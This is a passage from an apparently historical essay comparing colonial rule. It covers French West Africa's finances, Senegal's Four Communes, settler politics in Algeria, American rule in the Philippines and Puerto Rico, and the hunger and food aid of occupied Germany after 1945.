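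Huillery (2014) found in *The Black Man's Burden* that French West Africa took 0.29 per cent of French public spending on average, of which 0.24 points went on the military and central administration and only 0.05 on developing the colonies. These figures cover 1844 to 1957, according to a passage from Huillery quoted in the blog post *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*. French taxpayers supplied about 2 per cent of the federation's revenue, and Africans paid nearly all the rest. The salaries of French officials absorbed a disproportionate share of spending there.

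The same problem existed across the empire. *Fiscal Capacity and Dualism in Colonial States* (Cogneau, Dupraz and Mesplé-Somps, 2021) uses archival budgets to study French colonial governments from 1830 to 1962. These governments raised substantial revenue but could provide few services with it because each official and teacher cost so much. Naoroji had made a similar complaint about the Europeans on India's payroll.

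*Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) challenges the view, long held by many historians, that the empire was a heavy burden on France. Jacques Marseille argued in 1984 that most French colonies imported more than they exported, and concluded that French taxpayers and investors had sent them the money to pay for the difference. The 2024 paper found little of this money in the French and colonial accounts, and concluded that French military spending in the colonies, including soldiers' pay, covered most of the gap. After allowing for that spending, it estimates that private money flowed out of the colonies at a rate comparable to the drain from British India.

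France spent 1.3 per cent of its national income on the empire between 1833 and 1962, and 82 per cent of that was military. The annual average was about 0.5 per cent until 1939. It rose to 3.2 per cent between 1946 and 1962, mainly because of the wars in Indochina and Algeria. Development aid over the whole period was 0.2 per cent of national income, well below what France gives today. This figure overstates what Africans and Asians received, since half of the aid went to Algeria, which had a large settler population. The figures also exclude the local taxes that subjects paid and the labour they provided.

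By the checks in the first section, French West Africa before 1945 looks like extraction. The population paid for French rule, owed forced labour and had no date for when that rule would end. There was also neglect. *Enforcing Colonial Rule* (Cogneau and Mo, 2024) studied the head tax and military conscription in the federation, and found that officials eased their demands in times of crisis but largely ignored local troubles such as droughts and falls in crop prices.

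### A deputy for four towns

Senegal's Four Communes were the ports of Saint-Louis, Gorée, Rufisque and Dakar. France had held trading posts on this coast since the seventeenth century, and in 1848 the Second Republic gave the inhabitants of its settlements there the right to elect a deputy. Later governments abolished the seat and then restored it, and between 1872 and 1887 the four towns also gained elected councils. Africans born in the towns could vote without giving up Islamic law, while people a few miles inland with the same language and religion were subjects.

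For decades the deputies were Frenchmen or members of mixed-race trading families. In the early twentieth century officials and judges began to narrow the Africans' rights, arguing that a man could vote in the Communes without being a French citizen. In 1914 the voters elected Blaise Diagne, a customs official from Gorée and the first Black African to sit in the French parliament. Plague broke out in Dakar that year. The authorities burned African homes and began moving their owners to a new district. The residents resisted, with Diagne's support, and this led the governor-general to stop the removals.

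Diagne then won a 1915 law under which men from the Communes served in the regular French army instead of the colonial troops, and a 1916 law that declared them and their descendants citizens. The indigénat did not apply to them, and their children had a better chance of French schooling and a government job. By the late 1930s there were nearly 80,000 of these citizens.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the vote. The Communes were older, richer and better educated than the interior, and their people had lived under French law for generations. Diagne also won his laws during a war, when France badly needed soldiers, and he offered his voters' service in return for citizenship. But other West Africans supplied soldiers too, and they remained subjects. The vote gave the Communes a representative in Paris who could demand something in return for their service.

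The vote did little for people outside the four towns. In 1918 the prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, sent Diagne to recruit soldiers across West Africa, and Diagne raised over 60,000 men, most of them subjects. In 1930 he went to Geneva as a French delegate and defended his government's position on forced labour, which his voters did not have to do. The vote seems to have worked for the people who held it much as it did for voters in France, and Diagne's position in Paris depended on staying on good terms with the government. Officials in Senegal also weakened the voters' influence in 1920 by replacing an elected council with one in which chiefs from the interior, who depended on the administration, sat beside the members from the towns.

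### The laws of 1946

After the liberation of France, the provisional government called elections for an assembly to write a new constitution, and for the first time allowed some African subjects to vote. Citizens and non-citizens elected separate deputies, and only some non-citizens, such as veterans, officials and chiefs, could register. In the autumn of 1945, the non-citizens elected Félix Houphouët-Boigny, a doctor and cocoa planter from Côte d'Ivoire, as one of their deputies. He led a union of African planters who lost workers every year when officials rounded up labourers for European plantations.

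Houphouët-Boigny sponsored a bill to ban forced labour in the overseas territories, and the assembly passed it without debate in April 1946. In May it passed a second law, named after the Senegalese deputy Lamine Guèye, which gave citizenship to all subjects in the overseas territories and Algeria. Neither law created equal voting rights, but African deputies had taken less than six months to end forced labour, which French men had not ended in nearly a century of voting.

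Forced labour was probably already on its way out. France had ratified the international convention on forced labour in 1937, and a conference of colonial governors at Brazzaville in 1944 had recommended phasing out the practice within five years. Around the same time, the government ended the indigénat by decree, without a law from the African deputies. France had also just emerged from a German occupation that sent hundreds of thousands of Frenchmen to work in German factories, and the left had a majority in the assembly. In Côte d'Ivoire, a reforming governor, André Latrille, already wanted to end the system, and many workers were running away. The African deputies turned the intention to end forced labour within five years into an immediate ban. This mattered because European planters were organising to delay abolition.

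Frederick Cooper's *Decolonization and African Society* (1996) describes how African workers used their new status. French leaders insisted that the colonies were part of France, so they struggled to justify paying an African clerk or railwayman less than a Frenchman for the same job. Workers in Dakar held a general strike in January 1946. In October 1947 railway workers across French West Africa struck for a single pay scale, and most stayed out for more than five months. African deputies and unions then won a law on equal treatment in the civil service in 1950, a labour code with a forty-hour week and paid holidays in 1952, and family allowances for private-sector workers in 1956.

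Each step made it easier to ask for the next. As citizens, Africans could eventually ask for French pensions, schools and hospitals, and there were far too many of them for French taxpayers to be comfortable paying for it all. The journalist Raymond Cartier argued in 1956 that France would do better to spend the money at home. A law passed that year gave every adult in French Africa a vote on a single electoral roll, and gave elected African governments control of much of their own budgets. Workers who wanted more now had to ask an African minister, who would have to raise the money from African taxpayers. On Cooper's account, this made it much easier for France to leave. By the end of 1960 all of French West Africa was independent.

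The fiscal figures support only part of this. Cogneau and colleagues found that annual spending on the empire, excluding Algeria and Indochina, rose from 0.39 per cent of French national income between the wars to 0.69 per cent after 1945. Some of this spending was military, and American Marshall grants covered about a sixth of the civilian subsidy from 1947 to 1952. France could afford the expense. The public investment programme that began in 1946 was initially worth up to 10 per cent of West and Equatorial Africa's national income, but it was a small part of the French budget.

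Cooper's argument doesn't depend on equality having already become ruinous, though, because French officials could see where the claims were heading. Cogneau and colleagues also found, in their earlier article, that high salaries still limited what colonial governments could provide after the war, despite much larger revenues and subsidies. France had other reasons to leave. It had lost the war in Indochina in 1954 and was fighting in Algeria, neighbouring Ghana became independent in 1957, and most African leaders were willing to keep close ties with Paris. The cost of meeting the claims gave France a financial reason to leave, but without nationalist pressure it could have gone back on its promises instead.

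### Algeria and the settlers' votes

France began the conquest of Algeria in 1830 and fought for decades, burning crops and villages to break resistance. War, famine and disease may have reduced the population from around 3 million to the 2.1 million that officials counted in 1872, though the earlier figure is uncertain. Mill had cited the French in Algiers as settlers who made fair government harder, and the change of regime in 1870 is a partial test of his claim.

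Napoleon III took away the settlers' seats in parliament after his coup of 1851. In 1863 his government decreed that Algerian tribes owned the land they had long used, which infuriated settlers who wanted to buy it. Surveyors who applied the decree still assigned a good deal of land to the state, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the famine of 1866–68 under the emperor's military administration. But after he fell in 1870, the new Republic restored the settlers' deputies and put civilians in charge, and land began to change hands much faster.

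A large revolt broke out in eastern Algeria in 1871. After putting it down, the government confiscated around 450,000 hectares and settled some of the land with refugees from Alsace and Lorraine, which Germany had just annexed. In 1873 parliament passed a law on Algerian property that settlers named after its sponsor, Auguste Warnier, the deputy for Algiers. It brought Algerian land under French property law, which let any co-owner force a sale. A speculator could buy a small share of a family's land from one relative and then force an auction of the whole property. By the middle of the twentieth century Europeans owned some 2.7 million hectares, including much of the best farmland. Cogneau and colleagues estimate that in 1925 settlers made up 9 per cent of North Africa's population and received 49 per cent of its income.

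The settlers also used their influence in Paris to block reform. In 1936 the Socialist prime minister Léon Blum and Maurice Viollette, a former governor-general of Algeria, proposed a bill to give a full vote to about 21,000 educated or decorated Muslims without making them give up Islamic law. The concession was small and would have left the settlers in control of every seat, but Algeria's European mayors threatened to resign together, and the bill never came to a vote in the Chamber of Deputies.

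On 8 May 1945, as France celebrated the German surrender, police in the town of Sétif fired on Muslims carrying a nationalist flag. Crowds killed about a hundred Europeans in the following days, and the army, helped by settler militias, killed Muslims across the region. French officials admitted to just over a thousand Muslim deaths. The Algerian government says 45,000, and most historians' estimates lie in between.

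In 1947 the French parliament gave Algeria its own assembly, with sixty seats for each of two electoral colleges. The first college had about half a million voters, mostly Europeans but including some 60,000 Muslims whom France considered sufficiently qualified. The second had about 1.3 million voters, all Muslim men. Since Algeria had around 8 million Muslims and fewer than a million Europeans, each seat in the second college represented about eight times as many people as a seat in the first. The governor-general or any thirty members could require a two-thirds majority, which gave the European side a veto. The statute gave Muslim women the vote in principle but left the assembly to decide how they would use it, which the assembly never did.

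Even this was more than the administration was ready to allow. The main nationalist party did very well in the town elections of October 1947. Under pressure from settler politicians, the government then replaced the governor-general with Marcel-Edmond Naegelen, a Socialist. His officials arrested many nationalist candidates and stuffed ballot boxes in the assembly elections of April 1948. The two nationalist parties got 17 of the 60 Muslim seats, and most of the rest went to candidates the administration had picked. Algerians who had hoped to win self-government by voting now had good reason to think they couldn't.

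After this failure, younger nationalists formed the National Liberation Front, which began an armed revolt on 1 November 1954. In the French election of January 1956, a coalition that had campaigned for peace in Algeria won the most seats on the moderate left. Guy Mollet, the coalition's prime minister, went to Algiers in February to install a liberal minister. Settlers pelted him with tomatoes, and he dropped his candidate within hours. In March parliament gave him special powers by a very large majority, and the government sent conscripts to fight.

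French forces used torture throughout the war. In 1955 an official inspector reported that the police were using water and electric shocks on suspects, and proposed regulating these methods instead of banning them. In 1957 the government gave police powers in Algiers to paratroopers, who broke the Front's bombing network by arresting people in large numbers and torturing many of them. Paul Teitgen, a senior official in the city whom the Gestapo had tortured, counted 3,024 detainees who had disappeared, and resigned. French newspapers published accounts of all this, though the authorities seized some issues and banned a book by one of the victims, the journalist Henri Alleg. The army also moved about two million villagers into camps. The Front killed civilians too, mostly Muslims, and massacred many of France's Algerian auxiliaries after the war. Estimates of Algerian deaths during the war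 range from around 250,000 to 1.5 million, the Algerian government's figure.

### Was Mill right about settlers?

Algeria fits Mill's prediction well on land and political rights. Settler deputies sponsored the land law, settlers stopped the 1936 reform, and Mollet gave way to a settler crowd after French voters had elected him to make peace. With a weaker settler lobby, Algeria might have followed Tunisia and Morocco. These French protectorates had large settler minorities but no seats in the National Assembly, and both became independent in 1956 after much less bloodshed. Their settlers also lobbied Paris, and the comparison is imperfect because Algeria had more Europeans and France legally regarded it as part of its own territory.

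Settlers cannot explain the worst abuses of French rule outside Algeria. Equatorial Africa had very few settlers, but many workers died there building the Congo-Océan railway. France fought as hard in Indochina as in Algeria, though settlers were a tiny share of Indochina's population. Even in Algeria, the conquest was at its most brutal before the settlers had any deputies. Subjects in colonies without settlers were less at risk of losing their land, but they still had nobody in Paris to object when officials forced them to work. Algeria's settlers also brought in public money. In 1958, at the start of a large investment plan, French civil subsidies reached 16 per cent of Algerian national income, according to Cogneau and colleagues. But that was four years into a war, and it is difficult to tell how much of the money reached Muslims.

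Mill also expected the public at home to side with the settlers, and for a long time it did. This changed when mainland families began to lose sons in the war, and after the settlers and the army had helped to bring down the government in May 1958 and return Charles de Gaulle to power, expecting him to keep Algeria French. De Gaulle abolished the separate colleges and gave Muslim women the vote, but later concluded that France could not hold the country. In January 1961 three-quarters of voters supported self-determination for Algeria. In April 1962 more than 90 per cent approved the agreement that led to independence that July. The government held the April referendum only in mainland France and its overseas departments and territories, so the settlers could not vote in it.

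## The Philippines and Puerto Rico under the United States

The United States gave up the Philippines on 4 July 1946, a date it had set twelve years earlier. France didn't leave Algeria until 1962. In 1946 American forces were also running Japan and part of Germany, and those occupations have a far better reputation than American rule in the islands taken from Spain in 1898. The same country ruled in all these places, so national character alone can't explain why the United States rebuilt Germany and Japan. Americans also fought a long war to hold the Philippines and still govern Puerto Ricans without giving them a voting member of Congress.

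### War, schools and a promise

Spain ceded the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam to the United States in December 1898, and the United States paid $20 million for the Philippines. Filipino revolutionaries under Emilio Aguinaldo had already declared independence, but neither government let them take part in the negotiations. Fighting between Aguinaldo's army and American troops began near Manila in February 1899. President Theodore Roosevelt declared the war over in July 1902, though fighting continued in the Muslim south for another decade.

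More than 4,000 American soldiers and about 20,000 Filipino fighters died in the Philippine-American War. Most accounts put Filipino civilian deaths at up to 200,000, mainly from hunger and disease, but the historian Ken De Bevoise attributed more than a million deaths to the war, directly or indirectly, in a population of about seven million. Much of the difference comes from disagreement over how many deaths from cholera and other epidemics the war caused. The American army made epidemics worse by burning crops and forcing villagers into guarded zones in provinces such as Batangas. On the island of Samar, General Jacob Smith told a subordinate to kill everyone able to bear arms, which he said meant anyone aged ten or older.

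Americans at home learned of this from soldiers' letters that reached the newspapers, and in 1902 a Senate committee took evidence from veterans who described forcing water down prisoners' throats to make them talk. A court-martial convicted Smith but only admonished him, and Roosevelt then retired him from the army. Voters had already had a chance to object in 1900, when William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president, campaigned against keeping the islands. He lost, but prosperity and the currency also mattered to voters, so the result is weak evidence that they supported keeping the islands.

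The civilian government that followed spent heavily on schools. About a thousand American teachers had arrived by 1902 to teach in English, and by the 1920s more than a million children were enrolled. A 1925 survey found that most pupils left within about four years, often with poor English. Philippine taxes paid for the schools and the rest of the civil government, while American taxpayers paid for the army and navy.

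Congress limited companies to 1,024 hectares of public land in the Philippines, which kept out the largest American plantations. Anti-imperialists supported the limit, as did American beet growers, who feared competition from Philippine sugar. Only a few thousand American civilians ever lived in the islands, so there was no settler lobby like the one in Algeria. But Filipino landlords kept their estates, and tenants gained little.

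In 1907 about 100,000 men who met property, literacy or office-holding qualifications elected a Philippine Assembly, and candidates who favoured independence won most of the seats. An appointed commission served as the upper house, with an American majority until President Woodrow Wilson gave Filipinos most of the seats in 1913. In a 1916 law, Congress replaced the commission with an elected senate and promised independence "as soon as a stable government can be established therein". The US Senate had voted for a deadline, but the House rejected it, which left American officials to decide when the government was stable. Wilson told Congress in 1920 that the government was stable, but his successor, Warren Harding, sent a mission that concluded the Filipinos were not ready. The law had the same weakness as Mill's plan for India, because the rulers judged when their own rule should end.

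### Why Congress let the Philippines go

Congress set a date for independence only when powerful groups in the United States wanted one. From 1909 most Philippine goods entered the American market duty-free, and by the early 1930s the United States bought about four-fifths of the islands' exports, sugar above all. After American farm prices collapsed in the years following 1929, beet and cane growers wanted a tariff on Philippine sugar, as did American investors in Cuban sugar. Dairy farmers and cottonseed producers wanted one on coconut oil, which was used in margarine and soap. Congress was reluctant to tax imports from territory under the American flag, so the farm lobbies supported independence, which would make the Philippines a foreign country.

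Opponents of Filipino immigration, including trade unions and exclusion societies, also pressed for independence because it would let Congress close the border to Filipinos. Filipinos were American nationals, so the 1924 law that shut out nearly all other Asians did not apply to them. By 1930 about 45,000 lived on the mainland, many of them farm workers in California. That January, white mobs attacked Filipinos in the town of Watsonville for several days and killed a young man, Fermin Tobera.

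Filipino leaders also campaigned for independence. Sergio Osmeña and Manuel Roxas went to Washington in 1931 and secured an independence law, which Congress passed over President Herbert Hoover's veto in January 1933. The Philippine legislature rejected it, partly because of its trade terms and American military bases, and partly because Manuel Quezon, Osmeña's rival, opposed it. Quezon then obtained the Tydings–McDuffie Act of March 1934, which was almost the same law but dropped the army bases and left naval bases to later negotiation.

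The Act created a Commonwealth with its own elected president for a ten-year transition, while Washington kept control of foreign affairs. The Philippines could send limited amounts of sugar, coconut oil and cordage to the United States without duty. From the sixth year it had to tax these exports at rising rates, and after independence the exports would face the full American tariff. American goods continued to enter the Philippines without duty or limit. Congress immediately cut Filipino immigration to fifty people a year, though Filipinos still owed allegiance to the United States. In 1935 it offered Filipinos on the mainland free one-way passage home, and about 2,000 accepted.

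Terms like these are hard to explain as generosity, and the American lobbies probably account for the timing as well. But the lobbies' self-interest is not the whole explanation. Since 1900, many Democrats had opposed keeping the islands, and Congress promised independence in 1916, when Philippine imports troubled few American farmers. Some Americans also thought the islands could not be defended against Japan, which had seized Manchuria in 1931, although Hoover's government argued that the danger from Japan was a reason to stay.

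Puerto Rico is a useful comparison because it also sold sugar to the mainland without duty. In 1936, after nationalists killed the island's American police chief, Senator Millard Tydings, who had sponsored the Philippine Act, proposed independence for Puerto Rico on harsher trade terms than the Philippines had received. His bill failed. Congress had never promised Puerto Rico independence, and American companies with large sugar holdings there would have had to pay the new tariff. Filipino nationalists and American farm lobbies had both wanted Philippine independence, though for very different reasons.

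The United States kept to the date for independence even though Japan had occupied the islands from 1942 and the war had destroyed much of Manila. However, a 1946 trade act required the Philippines to amend its constitution to give Americans equal rights to develop its land, minerals and public utilities, and Congress withheld the larger payments for war damage until the Philippines agreed. Congress also denied most American veterans' benefits to some 200,000 Filipino soldiers who had fought under American command but could not vote in American elections.

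### The Insular Cases

Congress could treat the islands this way because the Supreme Court had allowed it. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to everyone born in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction, and Americans had long understood this to include people born in the territories. Samoa News' *When the Supreme Court let a president get away with redefining birthright* notes that imperialists and anti-imperialists disagreed about keeping the islands but agreed that the islanders should not become citizens.

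In 1900 Congress put a duty on goods shipped from Puerto Rico to the mainland, although the Constitution requires duties to be uniform throughout the United States. Samuel Downes, a merchant, paid the duty on a cargo of oranges and sued to recover it. In *Downes v. Bidwell* (1901) the Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four. Justice Edward White reasoned that Puerto Rico belonged to the United States without being part of it, since Congress had not incorporated it as a future state, and that only certain fundamental rights limited Congress in such a territory. Justice Henry Brown, also in the majority, wrote that it might be impossible for a time to govern "alien races" by Anglo-Saxon principles. Chief Justice Melville Fuller warned in dissent that an unincorporated territory could remain in limbo indefinitely.

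White's reasoning gradually became the settled view. In *Dorr v. United States* (1904) the Court held that defendants in the Philippines had no constitutional right to a jury. Congress gave Puerto Ricans citizenship in 1917, but in *Balzac v. Porto Rico* (1922) the Court unanimously held that this did not give them a right to a jury either. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former governor of the Philippines, wrote the opinion.

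These rulings, called the Insular Cases, still stand, and courts have even used them to protect local wishes. People born in American Samoa are nationals but not citizens, and John Fitisemanu, a Samoan living in Utah, sued because he could not vote there. According to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Gets a Chance to Revisit America's Imperialist Past*, American Samoa's government opposed him, arguing that automatic citizenship would threaten its traditions and its right to decide for itself. An appeals court relied on the Insular Cases to rule against him, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor had called that year for overruling the Insular Cases, but no majority has joined them.

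The question became more urgent in 2026. CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order* reported that on 30 June the justices ruled six to three against President Donald Trump's attempt to deny citizenship to some children of immigrants. In August he signed a narrower order. Its exceptions, quoted in CBS News' *Trump issues new executive orders aimed at birthright citizenship*, include some births in territories "where citizenship is not conferred by Federal statute". A federal statute confers citizenship in Puerto Rico, so the clause would matter there only if Congress repealed that statute. *The New Threat to Citizenship in U.S. Territories* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Morgan Griffith, a Republican congressman, as saying that Congress can take away by statute the rights it gave the territories by statute. Ya Libnan's *Trump targets birth tourism and citizenship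 in new executive orders* (2026) reported that a bill to end automatic citizenship there was not expected to pass.

A federal district court blocked the August order on 25 November, according to *Federal Court Blocks New President Trump Birthright Citizenship Executive Order* (2026), a press release from the ACLU, one of the groups that brought the case. The passage it quotes from the judge concerns children born "within the United States". The Insular Cases put in doubt whether that phrase includes Puerto Rico.

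### Citizens without a vote

A Puerto Rican who moves to Florida can vote for president and for members of Congress, but loses both rights after moving back. The island has elected its own governor since 1948 and has had its own constitution since 1952. Its resident commissioner sits in the U.S. House of Representatives but cannot vote on the final passage of bills. Residents pay Social Security and Medicare taxes, but most owe no federal income tax on what they earn on the island.

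Congress has used its power over the territories to give their residents fewer benefits than residents of the states. Supplemental Security Income pays cash to poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled, but residents of Puerto Rico are not eligible. José Luis Vaello Madero received it in New York and continued to receive it after moving back to the island in 2013. The government later sued him to recover more than $28,000. Two lower courts held that excluding him was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court disagreed by eight to one in 2022. The New Republic's *Neil Gorsuch Has a Critical Race Theory About Puerto Rico* describes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reasoning that Congress may consider the fact that islanders pay few federal income taxes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in her dissent that people poor enough to qualify pay little or no income tax in the states either.

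People in the Northern Mariana Islands, another territory, do receive the benefit. Their negotiators had it written into the agreement under which the islands joined the United States in the 1970s. In 2021 the House passed a bill that would have extended the programme to Puerto Rico, but the Senate, where the island has no members, did not.

Puerto Rico's government had meanwhile gone deep into debt, partly because mainland investors paid no tax on the interest from its bonds. Congress had barred the island from the ordinary bankruptcy process for local governments. In June 2016 it passed a law, PROMESA, that let a court reduce the debts and created a fiscal board of seven voting members, whom the president appoints. The governor sits on the board but cannot vote. The board can reject budgets that the island's elected legislature has passed. WLRN's *Ten years after a federal takeover, Puerto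 Rico takes stock* (2026) notes that the board held its first meeting in Manhattan and meets in English, though most islanders speak Spanish.

The board resembles the experts Mill wanted to put in charge of India, and its results are mixed. *Puerto Rico Debt and Oversight Board Explained* (Morales, 2026) cites the board's own figures, which show debt falling from over $70 billion to $37 billion. WLRN reports a fall from $73 billion to $31 billion. Without the law, creditors would have fought for their money in court with no orderly way to settle their claims. But about a third of public schools have closed during the board's ten years, although pupil numbers had long been falling. The power company's debts are still in dispute. According to The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Board Cites US$32M Fuel Cost* (2026), its remaining creditors claim about $12 billion, and the board has offered them $3 billion.

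By law, the board must leave once the island can borrow at reasonable rates and has balanced its budget for four consecutive years. In June 2026 the speaker of the island's House said that two budgets had qualified and two more were needed, according to El Nuevo Día's *Junta de Supervisión avala el nuevo presupuesto* (2026). The board's director said that late audited accounts were another obstacle to its departure. Trump dismissed most of the board's members in 2025, but Delgado (2026) reports in *The Financial Oversight and Management Board may have gained stability* that the removal of three of them has been permanently blocked.

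### Aid after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, within a month of Hurricane Harvey in Texas and Hurricane Irma in Florida. A 2019 study by Willison and colleagues compared the federal response to the three storms over six months, using records from Congress and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The University of Michigan's *Less hurricane aid, slower response to Puerto Rico than to Texas, Florida* summarises the results.

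| | Harvey, Texas | Irma, Florida | Maria, Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMA money for households after 9 days | Nearly $100 million | Nearly $100 million | Just over $6 million |
| FEMA money for households later | $1.28 billion at two months | $899 million at two months | $1 billion only after four months |
| Federal staff after 9 days | 30,000 | 16,200 | 10,000 |
| Federal staff at the peak | 31,000 | 40,000 | 19,000 |
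| Deaths | 103 | 84 | 2,975 |

The death figures are not directly comparable. The Texas and Florida figures count deaths that officials linked to the storms, while the Puerto Rico figure is an estimate of how many more people died over about five months than would have died without Maria. For nearly a year the island's official count was 64. The study also compared total aid instead of aid per person. Greater Houston alone had about twice Puerto Rico's population, so the gap in peak staffing looks smaller per person. But nearly everyone in Puerto Rico lost power, some for most of a year.

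Distance explains part of the delay, since Puerto Rico is about 1,000 miles from Florida and supplies have to come by sea or air. The storm closed the port of San Juan for several days, and containers then piled up there because roads were blocked and drivers and fuel were scarce. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, points out that FEMA was already dealing with the other two storms. FEMA had also sent out most of the stock in its Caribbean warehouse after Irma. Local capacity was also weak. *Race and Racism as Structural Determinants for Emergency and Recovery Response* describes an island already weakened by debt, austerity and emigration, and its power company was bankrupt before the storm. These weaknesses were partly connected to the island's status, though, because Congress made the rules on its borrowing and federal benefits.

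Willison and colleagues argue that geography cannot explain why money took months longer to reach Puerto Rico. In October 2017 Congress offered the island a loan of up to $4.9 billion. In January the Treasury refused to release the loan because it thought the island had too much cash. A law signed in February 2018 required the governor to produce recovery plans endorsed by the fiscal board. Texas and Florida, which had received grants in September, faced no such condition. Congress approved those grants before Maria formed, so they are weaker evidence of unequal treatment than they look. The later conditions are harder to attribute to weather or geography.

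The study can't show how much of the difference resulted from the island's lack of votes rather than from prejudice or distrust of a bankrupt government. Ignorance about Puerto Ricans' status may also have mattered. Carlos Rodríguez-Díaz, in *Academic Response to Storm-Related Natural Disasters*, cites a poll in which nearly half of mainland adults did not know that Puerto Ricans were citizens. Some mainland politicians did have a reason to care. Florida had about a million Puerto Rican residents who could vote there, and its governor, Rick Scott, visited the island repeatedly before his 2018 run for the Senate.

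### Puerto Rico's status in 2026

Puerto Ricans voted on their status four times between 2012 and 2024, and statehood received the most votes each time. The results are an unclear measure of support, since opponents boycotted the 2017 vote and only 23 per cent of voters took part. None of the votes bound Congress. In December 2022 the US House passed a bill to give Puerto Ricans a binding choice between statehood, independence and free association, in which the island would be sovereign but keep close ties to the United States by treaty. Only 16 Republicans supported it, according to El Nuevo Día's *Los demócratas piden acción al Congreso en favor de un plebiscito* (2026), and the Senate never voted on it.

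Governor Jenniffer González signed a formal request for statehood on 16 October 2026. Trump had said in May that admitting Puerto Rico would be a disaster because it would send more Democrats to Congress (El Nuevo Día, *Gobernadora firma resolución para pedir la estadidad para Puerto Rico*, 2026). That prediction is open to doubt, since González is a Republican and a Trump ally. The resident commissioner, Pablo José Hernández, is a Democrat who wants to keep the present arrangement. He could speak against a statehood bill on the House floor but could not vote on its passage.

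## The Western occupation of Germany, 1945 to 1955

Germans in 1945 had even less claim on American goodwill than Filipinos or Puerto Ricans. Their armies had overrun most of Europe, their government had murdered six million Jews, and the Americans first planned to keep them poor. Ten years later western Germany was a self-governing ally of the Western countries that had defeated it.

### A plan to keep Germany poor

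In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed breaking up Germany and closing down the industry of the Ruhr, its main coal and steel region. At a conference in Quebec, President Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short version that described a future Germany as "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". Churchill had disliked the idea at first, but Britain needed American credit. The plan soon leaked to the newspapers, and Roosevelt, who faced an election in November, backed away from it.

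Much of its spirit survived in JCS 1067, the directive that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to General Eisenhower in April 1945. They told him that Germany would "not be occupied for the purpose of liberation but as a defeated enemy nation" (*Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces*, 1945, German History in Documents and Images). He was to take no steps towards rebuilding the economy. He could import only what he needed to prevent starvation, or disease and unrest that might endanger his troops, and he had to keep Germans from living better than people in any neighbouring Allied country. He also had to remove anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi from public office and important private jobs. By the start of 1947 the Americans had dismissed 292,089 people and barred another 81,673, according to *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt,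 1970).

Besides its punitive measures, the directive let Germans form trade unions and, within limits, speak and worship freely, and it told the army to prepare for an eventual return to democratic politics. But Lewis Douglas, a financial adviser to General Lucius Clay, who ran the American zone from day to day, thought it made no sense to stop skilled workers from producing goods for a continent that was short of everything, and he resigned.

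The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed at Potsdam in the summer of 1945 that each occupier would take reparations mainly from its own zone, and that the Soviet Union would also receive some equipment from the western zones. In March 1946 these three powers and France agreed to hold German industry to about half its 1938 level. They capped steel output at 5.8 million tons a year, less than a third of what Germany had made before the war. Factories not needed for the permitted output were to go to countries that Germany had attacked.

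The Allies dismantled hundreds of plants in the western zones, but historians usually put the loss at only around 5 per cent of industrial capacity. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser estimated that western Germany still had more industrial plant in 1948 than in 1936, despite the bombing. Production was low mainly because coal, transport, food and usable money were scarce.

### Hunger

Germany had lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, including much good farmland, and millions of Germans expelled by eastern European governments were arriving. In July 1945 Clay estimated that people in the western zones were eating about a third less than the 2,000 calories a day that experts regarded as subsistence. Lorenz-Meyer's *To Feed the Hungry* reports that city dwellers were getting between 1,000 and 1,400 calories that year, while Ruhr miners got 3,000 or more because the economy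 depended on coal. It puts the ration at 1,250 by the end of October. A survey of the harvest then found that farms in the American zone could supply an ordinary consumer with only 938 calories a day until the following September. The imports Washington had approved would raise this to 1,100.

In the same weeks, Clinton Anderson, the US Agriculture Secretary, persuaded Truman to end meat rationing in the United States. Chester Bowles, who ran the rationing system, had proposed cutting Americans' meat, fats and oil by a tenth. They would still have eaten more than at any time between 1936 and 1944. Truman passed the proposal to Anderson and said he wanted to prevent the starvation of "the people who were our friends in the war". Anderson told him that supplies were ample.

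Germans had relatives among American voters, as Puerto Ricans did after Hurricane Maria. German Americans collected relief goods and pressed politicians to lift the army's ban on sending parcels. Lorenz-Meyer finds that these efforts achieved little until a world food crisis in early 1946 forced the government to take the shortage seriously. Mail to Germany resumed in April and parcels in June.

The winter of 1946–47 was the worst of the occupation. Rivers and canals froze, stopping the barges that carried coal and grain. In the spring, official rations in some Ruhr cities fell below 1,000 calories, and in April more than 300,000 miners stopped work for a day. Many people added to their rations with food from gardens, relatives on farms or trading on the black market. In 1946, eight in ten people interviewed in the American zone said they could add to their rations. People in bombed cities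 with nothing to trade were the least able to do so.

In the area that became West Germany, registered deaths ran at about 13 per thousand people in 1946 and 12 in 1947, compared with just under 12 for Germany in 1938. In the Soviet zone they were about 23 and 19. These crude rates aren't adjusted for the absence of young men who were dead or in captivity, and the Soviet zone had also suffered typhus and the first effects of the expulsions. Some accounts put deaths from hunger and cold that winter in the hundreds of thousands. If those accounts are right, the western registers suggest that most of the deaths were in the east. Western Germans went hungry for three years, but they did not suffer a famine on the scale of Bengal's, largely because food ships kept arriving.

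### Who paid for the food

Britain's zone included the Ruhr, whose cities were short of food, and cost British taxpayers about £80 million in 1946. Britain was itself relying on an American loan. That July it began rationing bread, which it had not done during the war, and the rationing lasted two years. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, complained that Britain was in effect paying reparations to Germany.

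The American money came from GARIOA (Government and Relief in Occupied Areas), a budget that Congress gave the army each year from 1946. It paid for food, fertiliser, fuel and medicine in Germany, Japan and other occupied territory, and its official purpose was to prevent starvation, disease and unrest that would hinder the occupation. Germany received about $1.6 billion before the programme ended there in 1950, slightly more than it later got from the Marshall Plan. The United States treated this aid as a debt, and in 1953 West Germany agreed to repay about a third of all its post-war American aid.

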